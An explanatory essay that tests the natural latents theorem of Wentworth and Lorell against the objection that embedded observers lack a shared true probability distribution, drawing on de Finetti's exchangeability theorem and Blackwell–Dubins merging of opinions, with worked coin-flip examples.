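# Do embedded observers share one true probability distribution? An objection to theories of natural abstraction

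## The objection and the assumption it attacks

Natural abstraction is the idea that different minds living in one world will arrive at much the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world work far better than others. If the idea is right, people, other animals and machine-learning systems should all develop something like the concept of a tree or temperature, however different their brains or circuits. The best-known formal version comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and his collaborator David Lorell. Their main theorem assumes that two agents assign exactly the same probabilities to certain things they both observe.

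The objection attacks the assumption that observers share one probability distribution. Real observers are embedded, meaning that each is a physical part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties this creates for theories of rational action, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen and a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to understand. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and her own actions are events within it. Two observers in Emmy's position have no obvious reason to share a probability distribution over anything.

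### What matters far away

Wentworth starts from the idea that most details of a thing make no difference to anything at a distance from it. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which introduced his research project, he proposed that for most systems the information relevant "far away" has far fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that these small summaries are the concepts people typically use. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he gave the example of a water bottle, which contains a vast number of particles but whose position can be summarised in six numbers. In the same interview he split the hypothesis into three parts: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use those abstractions, and the abstractions come from information that stays relevant at a distance. His mathematics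 mainly addresses the last part.

One early result, which he calls the telephone theorem, applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. If people in a row pass along a yes-or-no message and each gets it wrong one time in ten, then after ten people the report matches the original about 55% of the time, hardly better than a guess. Information that loses a fixed fraction at every step disappears, so the only information left far down the row is what each person passes on almost perfectly. A turning gear's speed carries across the whole gear in this way, but the jiggling of one atom does not.

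Wentworth also argues from language. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, even though there are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. The baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from.

"Information" here is probabilistic. One thing carries information about another if learning the first changes the probabilities of the second. The theory therefore needs a probability distribution before it can pick out a single abstraction, and the objection begins with the question of whose distribution that is.

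### A coin that Alice and Bob both watch

Suppose a dealer draws a coin from a bag and flips it repeatedly in front of Alice and Bob. The flips, X1, X2 and so on, are observables, variables whose values an agent can see. Alice believes the bag holds equal numbers of coins that land heads 90% of the time and coins that land heads 10% of the time. The kind of coin drawn is a latent variable, or latent, which Alice never sees but adds to her model to explain the flips. Her prior, the probability she gives each kind before any flip, is 50%.

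Alice's joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of coin and flips. When she averages over the coin, she gets her predictive distribution, which covers only the flips. It gives two heads a probability of 0.41 (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01), two tails the same, and each mixed result 0.09. If she also ignores the second flip, she gets the marginal distribution of the first, which gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each.

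The subject relies on a few measures from information theory. The entropy of a variable, −Σ p log₂ p, is its average uncertainty in bits. For Alice, the first flip has an entropy of 1 bit. After seeing it, she expects the second flip to match with probability 0.82, so the entropy of the second flip drops from 1 bit to 0.68. The drop of 0.32 bits is the mutual information between the flips, the amount that either one reveals about the other. KL divergence, Σ P log₂(P/Q), is the average evidence in bits that data from a distribution P give against a distribution Q. A third spectator who takes the flips for independent tosses of a fair coin would give each of the four results a probability of 0.25. If Alice's probabilities were right, each pair of flips would supply an average of 0.32 bits of evidence against him. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is the KL divergence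 of the joint distribution from the product of its marginals, and that product is the distribution the spectator believes.

Bob has another story about the bag. He thinks 32% of the coins are two-headed, 32% are two-tailed and 36% are ordinary fair coins.

| Event | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| First flip heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First two flips heads | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.09 | 0.09 |
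| First three flips heads | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| First four flips heads | 0.328 | 0.343 |

No bet on the first three flips could reveal a difference between Alice and Bob. But none of Bob's coins is Alice's 90% coin, and if the dealer has drawn what Bob would call a fair coin, Alice still can't tell from that which of her two kinds it is.

### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, took up this problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: models with identical predictions can have entirely different insides. They looked for the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers, whatever model Bob happens to use. (Theirs is not the only formal approach; Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* also lists condensation, a theory of concepts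 by Sam Eisenstat.)

The premise they call Agreement on Observables is an equation. Write X for the pair (X1, X2), and M^A and M^B for the two agents' models. Then for every possible value x,

P[X = x | M^A] = P[X = x | M^B].

A natural latent satisfies two further conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation holds if the observables are independent of one another once the latent is known. Both bags of coins satisfy mediation, because someone who knows which coin the dealer drew learns nothing more about the second flip from the first. Redundancy holds if each observable alone is enough to work out the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where the latent is the temperature and the observables are the detailed states of well-separated chunks. Any one chunk gives a very good estimate of the temperature, and the chunks are approximately independent given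 the temperature.

Alice's latent, the kind of coin, satisfies the mediation condition exactly but the redundancy condition poorly, because a single flip only cuts her uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47. A batch of five flips leaves 0.04 bits, so the kind of coin is approximately a natural latent over two batches of five.

The central result is called "mediator determines redund", where a redund is any variable that satisfies redundancy. Let Λ be a mediator between X1 and X2, and let Λ′ be a redund, so that Λ′ = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell explain that information common to X1 and X2 can only have come through Λ, and Λ′ is common to both. To prove the result, note that given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, and therefore so are f₁(X1) and f₂(X2). But these two are always equal. If, given that value of Λ, Λ′ takes some value with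 probability p, then the probability that both functions take it is p² by independence and p by equality. So p is 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

It follows that the agents can translate between their latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, so any mediator Bob uses as his latent determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and she wants a guarantee that Bob's latent will determine hers, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X1 or X2, since each trivially mediates between X1 and X2. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it a redund. So natural latents are the only mediators with this guarantee. When both agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, and the two are the same concept under different names.

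The proof uses Agreement on Observables at one step. "Mediator determines redund" is a theorem about variables in a single joint distribution, but Alice and Bob each have their own model. If both models give X the same probabilities, they can be glued together along X into one distribution that contains both latents. Otherwise, no single distribution reproduces both models, so the theorem can't be applied.

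In the example of the two bags of coins, the theorem gives Alice and Bob no useful translation for single flips or for batches of five, because each case fails one of its conditions. Over single flips they agree exactly, but Alice's latent is far from redundant. Her latent is nearly redundant over batches of five, but she and Bob begin to disagree at the fourth flip.

Exact natural latents are rare because they require some function of X1 to equal some function of X2 with certainty, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the mediation error by a KL divergence and the redundancy error by the entropy left in the latent once one observable is known. The uncertainty left in the translation is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For Alice's coin over single flips, this bound is 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because the latent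 has only 1 bit of entropy.

Wentworth and Lorell's own example works much better. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median, i.e. the face that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Her prior over the bias is uniform between 0 and 1. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median is almost a redund, since both batches usually have the same one, except when the coin is very close to fair. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. A rough check gives nearly the same number: 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of the prior lies in the zone where the median is a toss-up and has a full bit of uncertainty. Doubling the error gives the bound, so once Carol knows the bias, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her median remain. Wentworth and Lorell add that more careful bookkeeping halves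 this bound.

The theorem allows mediation and redundancy to hold only approximately, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that this tolerance does not in general extend to Agreement on Observables.

The premise also requires the agents to agree only about X, which need not include everything they observe. Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that the agents may disagree about other observables. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a large and messy neural network. Their odds need to match only on, say, the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. If some set of activations inside the network mediates between these two groups of numbers, those activations must approximately encode the bias of the die, whatever else Bob believes about the world.

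### Two readings of "one distribution"

The claim that Alice and Bob share a distribution can mean two things. On the agreement reading, they give the same probabilities to X, for whatever reason, and the theorem requires only this. Every probability in the theorem belongs to a model, M^A or M^B. The independence in the mediation condition is also defined by the agent's own model, and the proof uses no long-run frequencies. On the true-distribution reading, the environment has one true, objective distribution that generates every observer's data, and Alice and Bob agree because each has approximated it.

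The objection leaves the theorem's mathematics intact. It disputes how often the theorem's premise holds, and reading that premise as mere agreement between agents does little to settle this. Natural abstraction is a hypothesis about a wide variety of minds, including minds that nobody has met, so a chance match between two of them would not support it, and something has to produce the match. Wentworth and Lorell describe their agents as having learned models of the same environment and converged on the predictive distribution. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* the odds agree because both agents "basically understand how their environment works". An earlier statement of the mathematics, also called *Natural Latents*, takes a distribution over the variables as given. None of this strictly commits anyone to a true distribution, but a true distribution is the easiest explanation of why unrelated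 minds would converge.

Other researchers state the true-distribution reading more explicitly. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, 2026). *Approximate Homomorphisms* itself makes a more guarded claim, that two agents' inner representations can be expected to overlap in part if the data they learn from are similarly distributed. This claim assumes that the data are similar, which embedded observers put in doubt.

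Even if a true distribution exists, an embedded observer may not get close enough to it. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent much smaller than its world cannot include the true universe among its hypotheses. An idealised Bayesian in that position can still keep its total predictive loss within a bound, but its beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimates of latent variables may be bad. Bounded loss is weaker than the exact equality of predictions that the theorem requires.

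Wentworth's own account of where probabilities come from is also in tension with the true-distribution reading. On AXRP, Filan asked him how anything could be uncertain in a deterministic universe. Wentworth answered that many different states of the world produce the same observations. Nobody can tell by eye whether a billiard ball is here or a nanometre to the side, and after a few collisions that difference determines where every ball on the table ends up. An observer could not remove the uncertainty by knowing everything, because the atoms of one body cannot encode the state of all the other atoms. It seems to follow that a distribution depends on both the observer and the world. Someone with a ruler and someone with a microscope would have different distributions for the same table, and neither would be mistaken.

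### Four forms of the objection

Embedded observers have different positions and instruments, so they see different variables. Suppose Alice watches the flips while Bob, in the next room, only weighs the coins. Each has a distribution over what he or she observes, which is at best a marginal of a larger joint distribution that neither has. In this form of the objection, the one from different marginals, there is no common X for the premise to be about. When a reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* remarked that AI systems can learn from variables from which humans learn little, the reply was that the framework applies wherever two agents agree about some part of the world, even if they learned from different sources. Wentworth had similarly conceded, in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that people on an equatorial island who never encounter snow will never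 use the concept. He maintains only that natural abstractions are well separated, so that two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. These replies protect the theorem by narrowing its scope. It covers fewer concepts when two observers see less in common, and it covers none for Alice and Bob.

Observers who see the same things can still start from different priors. Suppose Alice and Bob are back in one room and both believe in Alice's two kinds of coin, but Bob begins 80% confident that the dealer has drawn the heads-heavy kind. He gives the first flip a 0.74 chance of heads, while she gives it 0.50. After one head, he expects another with probability 0.88, and she with 0.82. The equation between their predictive distributions fails even though they share X. Bayes' rule determines how an agent revises its probabilities but not where it should begin, so,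 according to an essay in Inference, two rational agents may consider the same evidence and assign different probabilities to a hypothesis. More flips shrink the gap, but Bob's odds on the heads-heavy coin always remain four times Alice's, so no finite run makes their predictions exactly equal.

Observers' actions raise a different difficulty. If the distribution of the observables X depends on what observers do, there is no independent distribution for them to discover. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who must accurately map a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong. In the coin version, Alice announces a probability of heads. If it is above one half, the dealer flips the tails-heavy coin, and otherwise the heads-heavy one. The chance of heads is then 0.1 or 0.9, but never the number she announced.

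The case is contrived, since few environments are designed to refute an observer, but a similar problem can arise without an adversary. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies an agent that chooses among candidate abstractions, which are ways of grouping the states of its environment, by how well they predict. Even when the true abstraction is among the candidates, a coarser one that merges two states with different best actions can score higher however the agent behaves, and the data the agent generates by acting on the coarser abstraction cannot refute it. The agent then keeps losing reward at a steady rate. An algorithm that scores the same candidates by the value of actions avoids this loss, so the failure depends on what the agent is trying to predict. Still, an agent with the coarse abstraction and an agent with the true one could share an environment indefinitely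 without the evidence bringing them into agreement.

The version of the objection based on subjective probability is the most sweeping, because it rejects the true generative distribution altogether. De Canson's *Beliefs about unobserved* discusses a position called radical subjective Bayesianism, on which agents ought to know all the logical consequences of their beliefs and are bound by no other norm. If that is right, Alice and Bob each have an opinion about how likely the coin is to land heads, but there is no true probability for those opinions to approximate. Their opinions may still coincide, so the agreement reading survives, but a shared true distribution can no longer explain why they should.

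Not everyone who thinks probability is in the mind goes so far. According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, E. T. Jaynes thought it was, but he also held that only one prior is correct for any given state of partial information. Two observers with the same information would then agree on the prior, but this does little to make embedded observers agree, because they hardly ever have the same information. People who believe in objective probabilities reject the objection more directly. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* describes such probabilities as distinct from the user's own and fit to guide them.

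Another worry is that the subjective view makes the abstractions themselves subjective. If temperature only reflects someone's ignorance of the molecules, then by the same reasoning an orange on the table is subjective, because nobody knows its exact atomic makeup. Yet a contributor to the discussion of *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* observes that oranges would still exist if people became fully certain about them. The point has some force, but it counts more against treating things as unreal because we are uncertain about them than against the view that probabilities are opinions.

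Defenders of a shared distribution have three main replies. The first is that shared evidence brings observers' opinions closer together. The second is that the world contains objective chances that opinions can follow. The third is that some facts are recorded in so many places, even at the quantum level, that observers in different positions can read the same record.

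## De Finetti's case that there is no true distribution, 1931 to 1974

The subjective form of the objection is much older than natural abstraction. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued for it in a 1931 essay, translated as *Probabilism* (1989), and connected the philosophy to a mathematical theorem in lectures published in 1937 and reprinted in English as *Foresight* (1992). In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), he wrote in capitals, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Bayesian Spectacles' blog post about the book, *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)*, takes its title from that sentence. De Finetti put belief in objective probability on a level with belief in the cosmic ether, or in fairies and witches.

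De Finetti held that every probability is somebody's degree of belief. Yet his theorem helps natural abstraction in one respect, because it shows how two people can share a latent variable even if their distributions differ.

### Probabilities as betting odds

In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), de Finetti measured a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Alice's probability of heads is the price, in dollars, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

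If Alice would pay 60 cents for a ticket on heads and 60 cents for a ticket on tails, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20, and she will collect exactly $1 however the coin lands. Prices that guarantee a loss are called incoherent. Alice avoids such a loss if and only if her prices follow the usual rules of probability: none is negative, a ticket on a certain event costs $1, and the prices of mutually exclusive events add up.

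The rule for conditional probability follows from the same argument. Let c be Alice's price for a ticket on E that counts only if A happens and is refunded otherwise. This ticket pays the same as one ticket on "E and A" plus c tickets on "not A". So c = P(E and A) + c(1 − P(A)), which gives c = P(E and A)/P(A). De Finetti thought this elementary formula contained everything correct in the usual accounts of learning from experience.

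Coherence rules out very little. De Finetti imagined a numerologist who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery, and the number 39 a probability of 8/10. To be coherent, the numerologist must give the pair at least 7/10, because the probability that at least one of them fails to appear is at most 1/10 plus 2/10, or 3/10. If he does, he has made no logical mistake, although de Finetti was willing to call him crazy. Ten flips of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and coherence requires only that their probabilities be non-negative and add up to one, which leaves each person 1,023 numbers to choose.

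De Finetti compared coherent opinions to views of one object from different places. The object's shape limits what anyone can see, but no viewpoint is the correct one. He observed that when thousands of people photograph a monument from the same spot, their tastes happen to coincide, and no hidden truth lies behind their agreement. Theories of natural abstraction treat the convergence of different minds as a sign that they have all found something in the world. De Finetti's comparison shows that convergence alone doesn't establish this, since the minds may have similar inclinations.

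### Why flipping the coin does not reveal its probability

De Finetti asked how flipping a coin a thousand times and counting heads could show that all 2^1000 possible sequences had been equally probable, when the flips produce only one of them. The law of large numbers doesn't help, because it implies only that the frequency of heads will *probably* be close to the probability of heads. A fair coin can land heads 600 times in a thousand. The probability of at least 600 heads is below one in a billion, but anyone who concludes from this that the coin is unfair is already relying on a judgement about what to do with small probabilities.

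Frequencies also require someone to decide what counts as a repetition. De Finetti's example is the death of Tizio, a 40-year-old Italian lawyer. His death counts as the death of a person, of a lawyer and of a 40-year-old Italian, and each class has its own frequency. De Finetti thought people choose between such classes because some are more useful than others. This could make a theory of natural abstraction circular. The theory was supposed to derive kinds of events from the true distribution, but if frequencies define that distribution, someone must first sort events into kinds.

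These arguments work best against people who define probability as frequency. Someone could instead hold that objective chance is a basic feature of the world and that frequencies are merely evidence about it. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) illustrates a difficulty for this view by imagining that God sets a coin's chance of heads with a dial and then separately chooses how every flip lands. Any sequence of flips is compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1, so it is mysterious why the flips should be evidence about the setting. De Finetti's theorem avoids this difficulty because it does not assume that the coin has an objective chance.

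### Exchangeability

Statisticians often try to estimate the "unknown probability" that a coin lands heads. A Japanese article on coin tossing, *コインの投げ上げに関する未知固定の確率について* (2001), quotes L. J. Savage's discussion of this practice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage wrote that the problem is natural if the probability is a property of the coin. On a strictly personal view, however, a person's own probabilities cannot be unknown to them. Since such estimates plainly work, a subjectivist has to explain what the statisticians are doing.

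De Finetti's explanation replaces the unknown probability with a symmetry in a person's opinions. A person's opinions about a series of coin flips are exchangeable if the probability they give a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. For example, six flips with two heads can come in 15 orders, and a person with exchangeable opinions gives all 15 the same probability.

The theorem concerns someone whose opinions are exchangeable however long the series continues. For such a person there is exactly one way of distributing weight over the numbers between 0 and 1, called μ, such that every sequence x1, …, xn with h heads and t tails has the probability

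P(x1, …, xn) = ∫₀¹ θ^h (1 − θ)^t μ(dθ).

The term θ^h (1 − θ)^t is the probability that a coin of bias θ produces the sequence in independent flips. The integral averages this probability over all possible biases, weighted by μ. So anyone with exchangeable opinions bets exactly like someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and has prior μ over that bias.

Schwarz's short proof treats the n flips as the start of a much longer series of N flips, of which a proportion r are heads. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those heads is equally probable, so the first n flips are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which a proportion r are marked "heads". If N is very large, replacing the balls would hardly change the probabilities, so the draws are almost independent and each gives heads with a probability close to r. Averaging over r and letting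 N grow without limit gives the formula. The "bias" θ is the limit of r, which is the long-run frequency of heads.

Suppose Dan has never thought about biases. He counts the heads, and after h heads in n flips he gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. For two heads followed by a tail he gets 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For a tail followed by two heads he gets 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the remaining order also gives 1/12. His opinions are exchangeable, and the μ that represents them is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Carol, who believes in an unknown bias and has a uniform prior over it, makes the same bets. No series of flips could therefore be evidence for one of them over the other, even though only Carol's model has a latent variable.

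The formula also explains why Alice and Bob, with their different bags of coins, agree about three flips and disagree about four. The probability of n heads in a row is the average of θ^n under μ. Their bags have the same averages for θ, θ² and θ³, but not for θ⁴. Two people can agree about any fixed number of flips and still have different μ, but if they agree about every number of flips, they must have the same μ.

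No embedded observer will ever see an infinite series, and exchangeability over a finite one is not quite enough to guarantee that opinions can be written as an average over biases. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and someone draws both, one after the other. The two orders are equally probable, so opinions about the draws are exchangeable, but no average over biases can reproduce them. Two heads are impossible, so μ would have to put all its weight on a bias of 0, but that would make two tails certain, and they are impossible too.

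Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, bounded the error when the series is finite. They measured it by variation distance, which limits how much two distributions can differ in the probability they give any event. If k observations belong to an exchangeable series of n, and each has c possible outcomes, their distribution is within 2ck/n of some average of distributions under which the observations are independent and identically distributed. If the number of outcomes is infinite, the bound is k(k − 1)/n. For ten coin flips out of a possible thousand, the first bound is 0.04, and for ten out of a million it is 0.00004. So a person whose opinions about a thousand flips are exchangeable must treat the first ten almost as if the coin had an unknown bias.

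### One latent, many distributions

De Finetti wrote decades before the work on natural latents, but his theorem implies that the long-run frequency is an exact natural latent for everyone with exchangeable opinions, whatever weights they give the biases. If X1 is the odd-numbered flips in an endless series and X2 is the even-numbered flips, then for anyone with exchangeable opinions the two halves are independent given the long-run frequency, so the frequency satisfies mediation. Both halves also have the same long-run frequency with probability 1, so either half reveals it, and the frequency satisfies redundancy too.

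Alice and Bob therefore share a latent, the long-run frequency of heads, despite their different bags. Alice is sure that it is 0.9 or 0.1, and Bob is sure that it is 1, 0.5 or 0. They still disagree about its value after seeing 90 heads in 100 flips. Alice is practically certain that she is watching the 90% coin, so she gives the next head a probability of 0.9. Bob has seen both faces, which rules out his two-headed and two-tailed coins, so he is certain that the coin is fair and gives the next head a probability of 0.5.

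So Agreement on Observables is sufficient but not necessary for sharing a latent. The theorem "mediator determines redund" needs only one distribution, so here it applies to Bob's without any reference to Alice's. Since Bob is certain that both halves have the same frequency, any mediator he uses between them must determine that frequency. Alice and Bob need to share only the certainty that one particular function of X1 equals one particular function of X2.

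Statisticians look for conclusions that hold whatever the unknown parameter may be. De Finetti suggested reading these as "multisubjective" results, which hold whatever opinion one has about the parameter. A multisubjective theory of abstraction would similarly look for variables that are natural latents under every distribution in some broad family, without asking which distribution is true. The long-run frequency is a natural latent under every exchangeable distribution.

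Coarser concepts may not pass it. The median of a thousand flips is nearly a natural latent for Carol, so "this coin favours heads" is a good concept for her. The spectator who is convinced that the coin is fair also has exchangeable opinions, but for him the median of one batch gives no information about the median of the next. His redundancy error is about one bit, and the concept is useless to him.

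People whose opinions are not exchangeable may not share even the frequency. Suppose Erin is sure that the coin will alternate and, like Alice, gives the first flip a 0.5 chance of heads. She already knows that the long-run frequency is one half, so as a latent it carries no information for her. She is unsure only which face comes up on the odd-numbered flips, and any single flip reveals it. Someone who thinks that wear makes heads more and more likely expects an early batch and a late batch to have different frequencies, so for him there is no single number that both could reveal.

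Schwarz notes that mathematicians have extended the theorem to weaker symmetries than exchangeability. Under one of these, two sequences are equally probable if they begin with the same face and contain each kind of transition (heads to tails, tails to tails and so on) equally often. Under suitable conditions, the latent is then a pair of long-run frequencies, one for heads after heads and one for heads after tails. Alice and Erin both satisfy this weaker condition, so they share a latent, though it is more complicated than the bias of a coin. The latents two observers share therefore depend on the symmetries they have in common.

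### Does no true distribution exist, or is none needed?

The theorem by itself shows only that people can reason about the coin as statisticians do without assuming it has a true bias. Someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads will also have exchangeable opinions, and the formula describes those opinions as well as it describes Dan's.

For the stronger conclusion de Finetti relied on a view about meaning. He argued that no experience can prove a probability judgement right or wrong, so it is meaningless to ask whether the judgement is true. This premise raises a problem for a theory about different minds in one world. Such a theory must assume an external reality, whose existence de Finetti dismissed in the same essay as a "pseudo-hypothesis". He considered a compromise that keeps the world and its laws and gives up only objective probability, but he doubted that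 much of it would remain, because physics had already turned laws such as Boyle's, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, into statements about the average behaviour of molecules. Most people who reject objective probability today would probably prefer that compromise to his own view, and they will need a different argument for it.

The weaker conclusion still matters because it removes one common reason for believing in a true distribution, the success of statistical inference. It doesn't remove the reason based on natural abstraction, that something has to explain why different minds agree. A realist about chance can accept the theorem and still ask why so many people judge coin flips to be exchangeable.

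That judgement is substantive. If Carol watches a thousand flips that alternate perfectly, her probability that the next is heads will be 501/1,002, or one half, and she will never notice the pattern. Schwarz argues from cases like this that a rational prior would not be exchangeable, since a long alternating run is some evidence that the alternation will continue. He also imagines two scientists whose opinions have radically different symmetries. After seeing the same data, one writes in a textbook that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other writes that it is 42 years. The second scientist's opinion seems unreasonable as well as unusual.

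De Finetti answered that asking for an objective reason why frequencies are stable is meaningless. One can ask only why a person expects them to be stable, and the answer will cite other opinions that the person finds simpler. He applied this to an objection from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, that insurance companies use probability theory and pay their shareholders real dividends. De Finetti replied that the managers were already practically certain of the dividend, so they had no right to be amazed when it arrived.

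This explains why the managers are not surprised, but it doesn't explain the dividend. A company that set its premiums by numerology could be just as confident beforehand, and it would probably go bankrupt. De Finetti came close to admitting this when he added that if our forecasts always failed, we would make different ones. People therefore revise their opinions, including opinions about symmetry, in response to events. But this may not require a true distribution. Past deaths occurred at fairly steady rates, and past coin flips showed no useful cycles. These are facts about what happened, which de Finetti counted as objective, and they could lead many people to the same judgments of symmetry without any further fact about what the probabilities really were. A realist will want to know why the steady rates should continue, but that is the general problem of induction, and calling the rates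 "chances" does not obviously solve it.

Schwarz offers another explanation, which suits embedded observers because it depends on their small size. Fifty flips have 1,125,899,906,842,624 possible outcomes, and no brain could store a separate probability for each. A distribution over a single bias can be stored as two numbers and updated by adding 1 to one of them after each flip. Minds with limited memory must therefore have some symmetry in their opinions. This seems right, but it doesn't favour exchangeability, since Erin's belief in alternation takes up even less memory than Carol's prior. More flips won't bring Carol to Erin's view either. Shared evidence can bring people closer to agreement if they differ only in how they weigh the biases, but Carol's opinions don't allow for a cycle.

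## Convergence of opinion as a reply, from 1954

One reply to the objection accepts that observers start from different priors but holds that shared evidence eventually removes the difference. L. J. Savage, who agreed with de Finetti that probabilities are personal, put forward a strong version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises his view as saying that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence bears on it. Two such people who see the same evidence will therefore end up agreeing. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart call this hope the optimistic thesis about learning, according to *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on persuasion in online debates.

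Suppose Alice and Bob have new priors over the coin's bias, both Beta distributions. Someone with the prior Beta(a, b) who sees h heads in n flips assigns probability (a + h)/(a + b + n) to heads on the next flip, as if they had seen a heads and b tails before the flips began. Alice has Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, and Bob has Beta(10, 2), which favours heads. The coin then lands heads 60% of the time.

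| Flips seen | Heads | Alice's probability of heads next | Bob's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.625 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.603 |

Ten times as many flips make the gap about ten times smaller, so after 10,000 flips it would be 0.0003. However, Savage wrote that his view of probability did not guarantee agreement on all questions, even among honest people who communicate freely.

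### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) extended the result from predictions of the next coin flip to predictions of the whole future, and from coins to almost any process. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, paraphrases their theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data", where "not too opinionated" has a precise meaning.

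Let P and Q be two people's probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. After n observations, the total variation distance between the two people's opinions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event:

d_n = sup_A |P(A | x1, …, xn) − Q(A | x1, …, xn)|.

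By the theorem, if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n tends to zero with Q-probability 1. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the same holds with P-probability 1, so both people are certain that their opinions will merge.

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, follows the likelihood ratio Z_n, which is the probability Q gives to the first n observations divided by the probability P gives them. By P's reckoning, the expected value of the next ratio always equals the present one. A non-negative quantity with this property settles down to some limit Z∞, and absolute continuity ensures that Q gives no probability to a limit of zero or infinity. The distance then has a simple formula:

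d_n = E_P[ |Z∞ − Z_n| | x1, …, xn ] / (2 Z_n).

The numerator is how far the ratio can still be expected to move, and it tends to zero while the denominator does not. The ratio can keep moving only while the two people predict different things, so once it stops, they must be predicting the same things. For Alice and Bob, if heads continue at 60%, the ratio settles at about 2.3, which means the whole sequence of flips remains about 2.3 times as probable for Alice as for Bob.

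Agreement about the whole future takes much longer than agreement about the next flip. After 1,000 flips, Alice and Bob differ by 0.3 percentage points about the next flip, by up to about 2 points about events in the next hundred flips, and by up to nearly 8 points about events that depend on the whole future. For instance, Alice gives a 46% chance that the long-run frequency of heads is above 0.6013, and Bob gives it 54%. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the theorem covers these long-run events too, and that opinions about all of them converge together.

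The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence can take. QuantEcon simulated two people with more extreme priors, Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), watching a coin with a bias of 0.65. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differed by about 0.01, but the distance between their predictions for the whole sequence of future flips had only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. That distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, and by the lecture's approximation it would take about 340,000 flips to reach 0.01.

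### Weak merging

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1994), who also studied players learning about one another in repeated games, defined a weaker kind of agreement. Two people's opinions merge weakly if, for any fixed number of future observations, their probabilities for events within that stretch eventually become and stay close. They may still disagree about the infinite future.

An example from QuantEcon shows how much the two notions can differ. Suppose Alice believes that an instrument's readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Bob believes the same, except that he thinks the nth reading is shifted upwards by 2/√n as the instrument warms up. Their forecasts for the next reading become arbitrarily close. But the distance between their forecasts for the whole future remains 1, because the evidence from the small shifts Bob expects adds up without limit. If he expected shifts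 of 2/n instead, the total evidence would be finite and their opinions would merge fully.

Weak merging with a true distribution is also the most that Alice and Bob can achieve. If the coin's bias is exactly 0.6, the true distribution gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of 0.6. Alice and Bob spread their priors continuously over all biases, so they give this event probability zero however many flips they see. Their next-flip forecasts still approach 0.6, and their opinions merge with each other, but proving this requires a different theorem.

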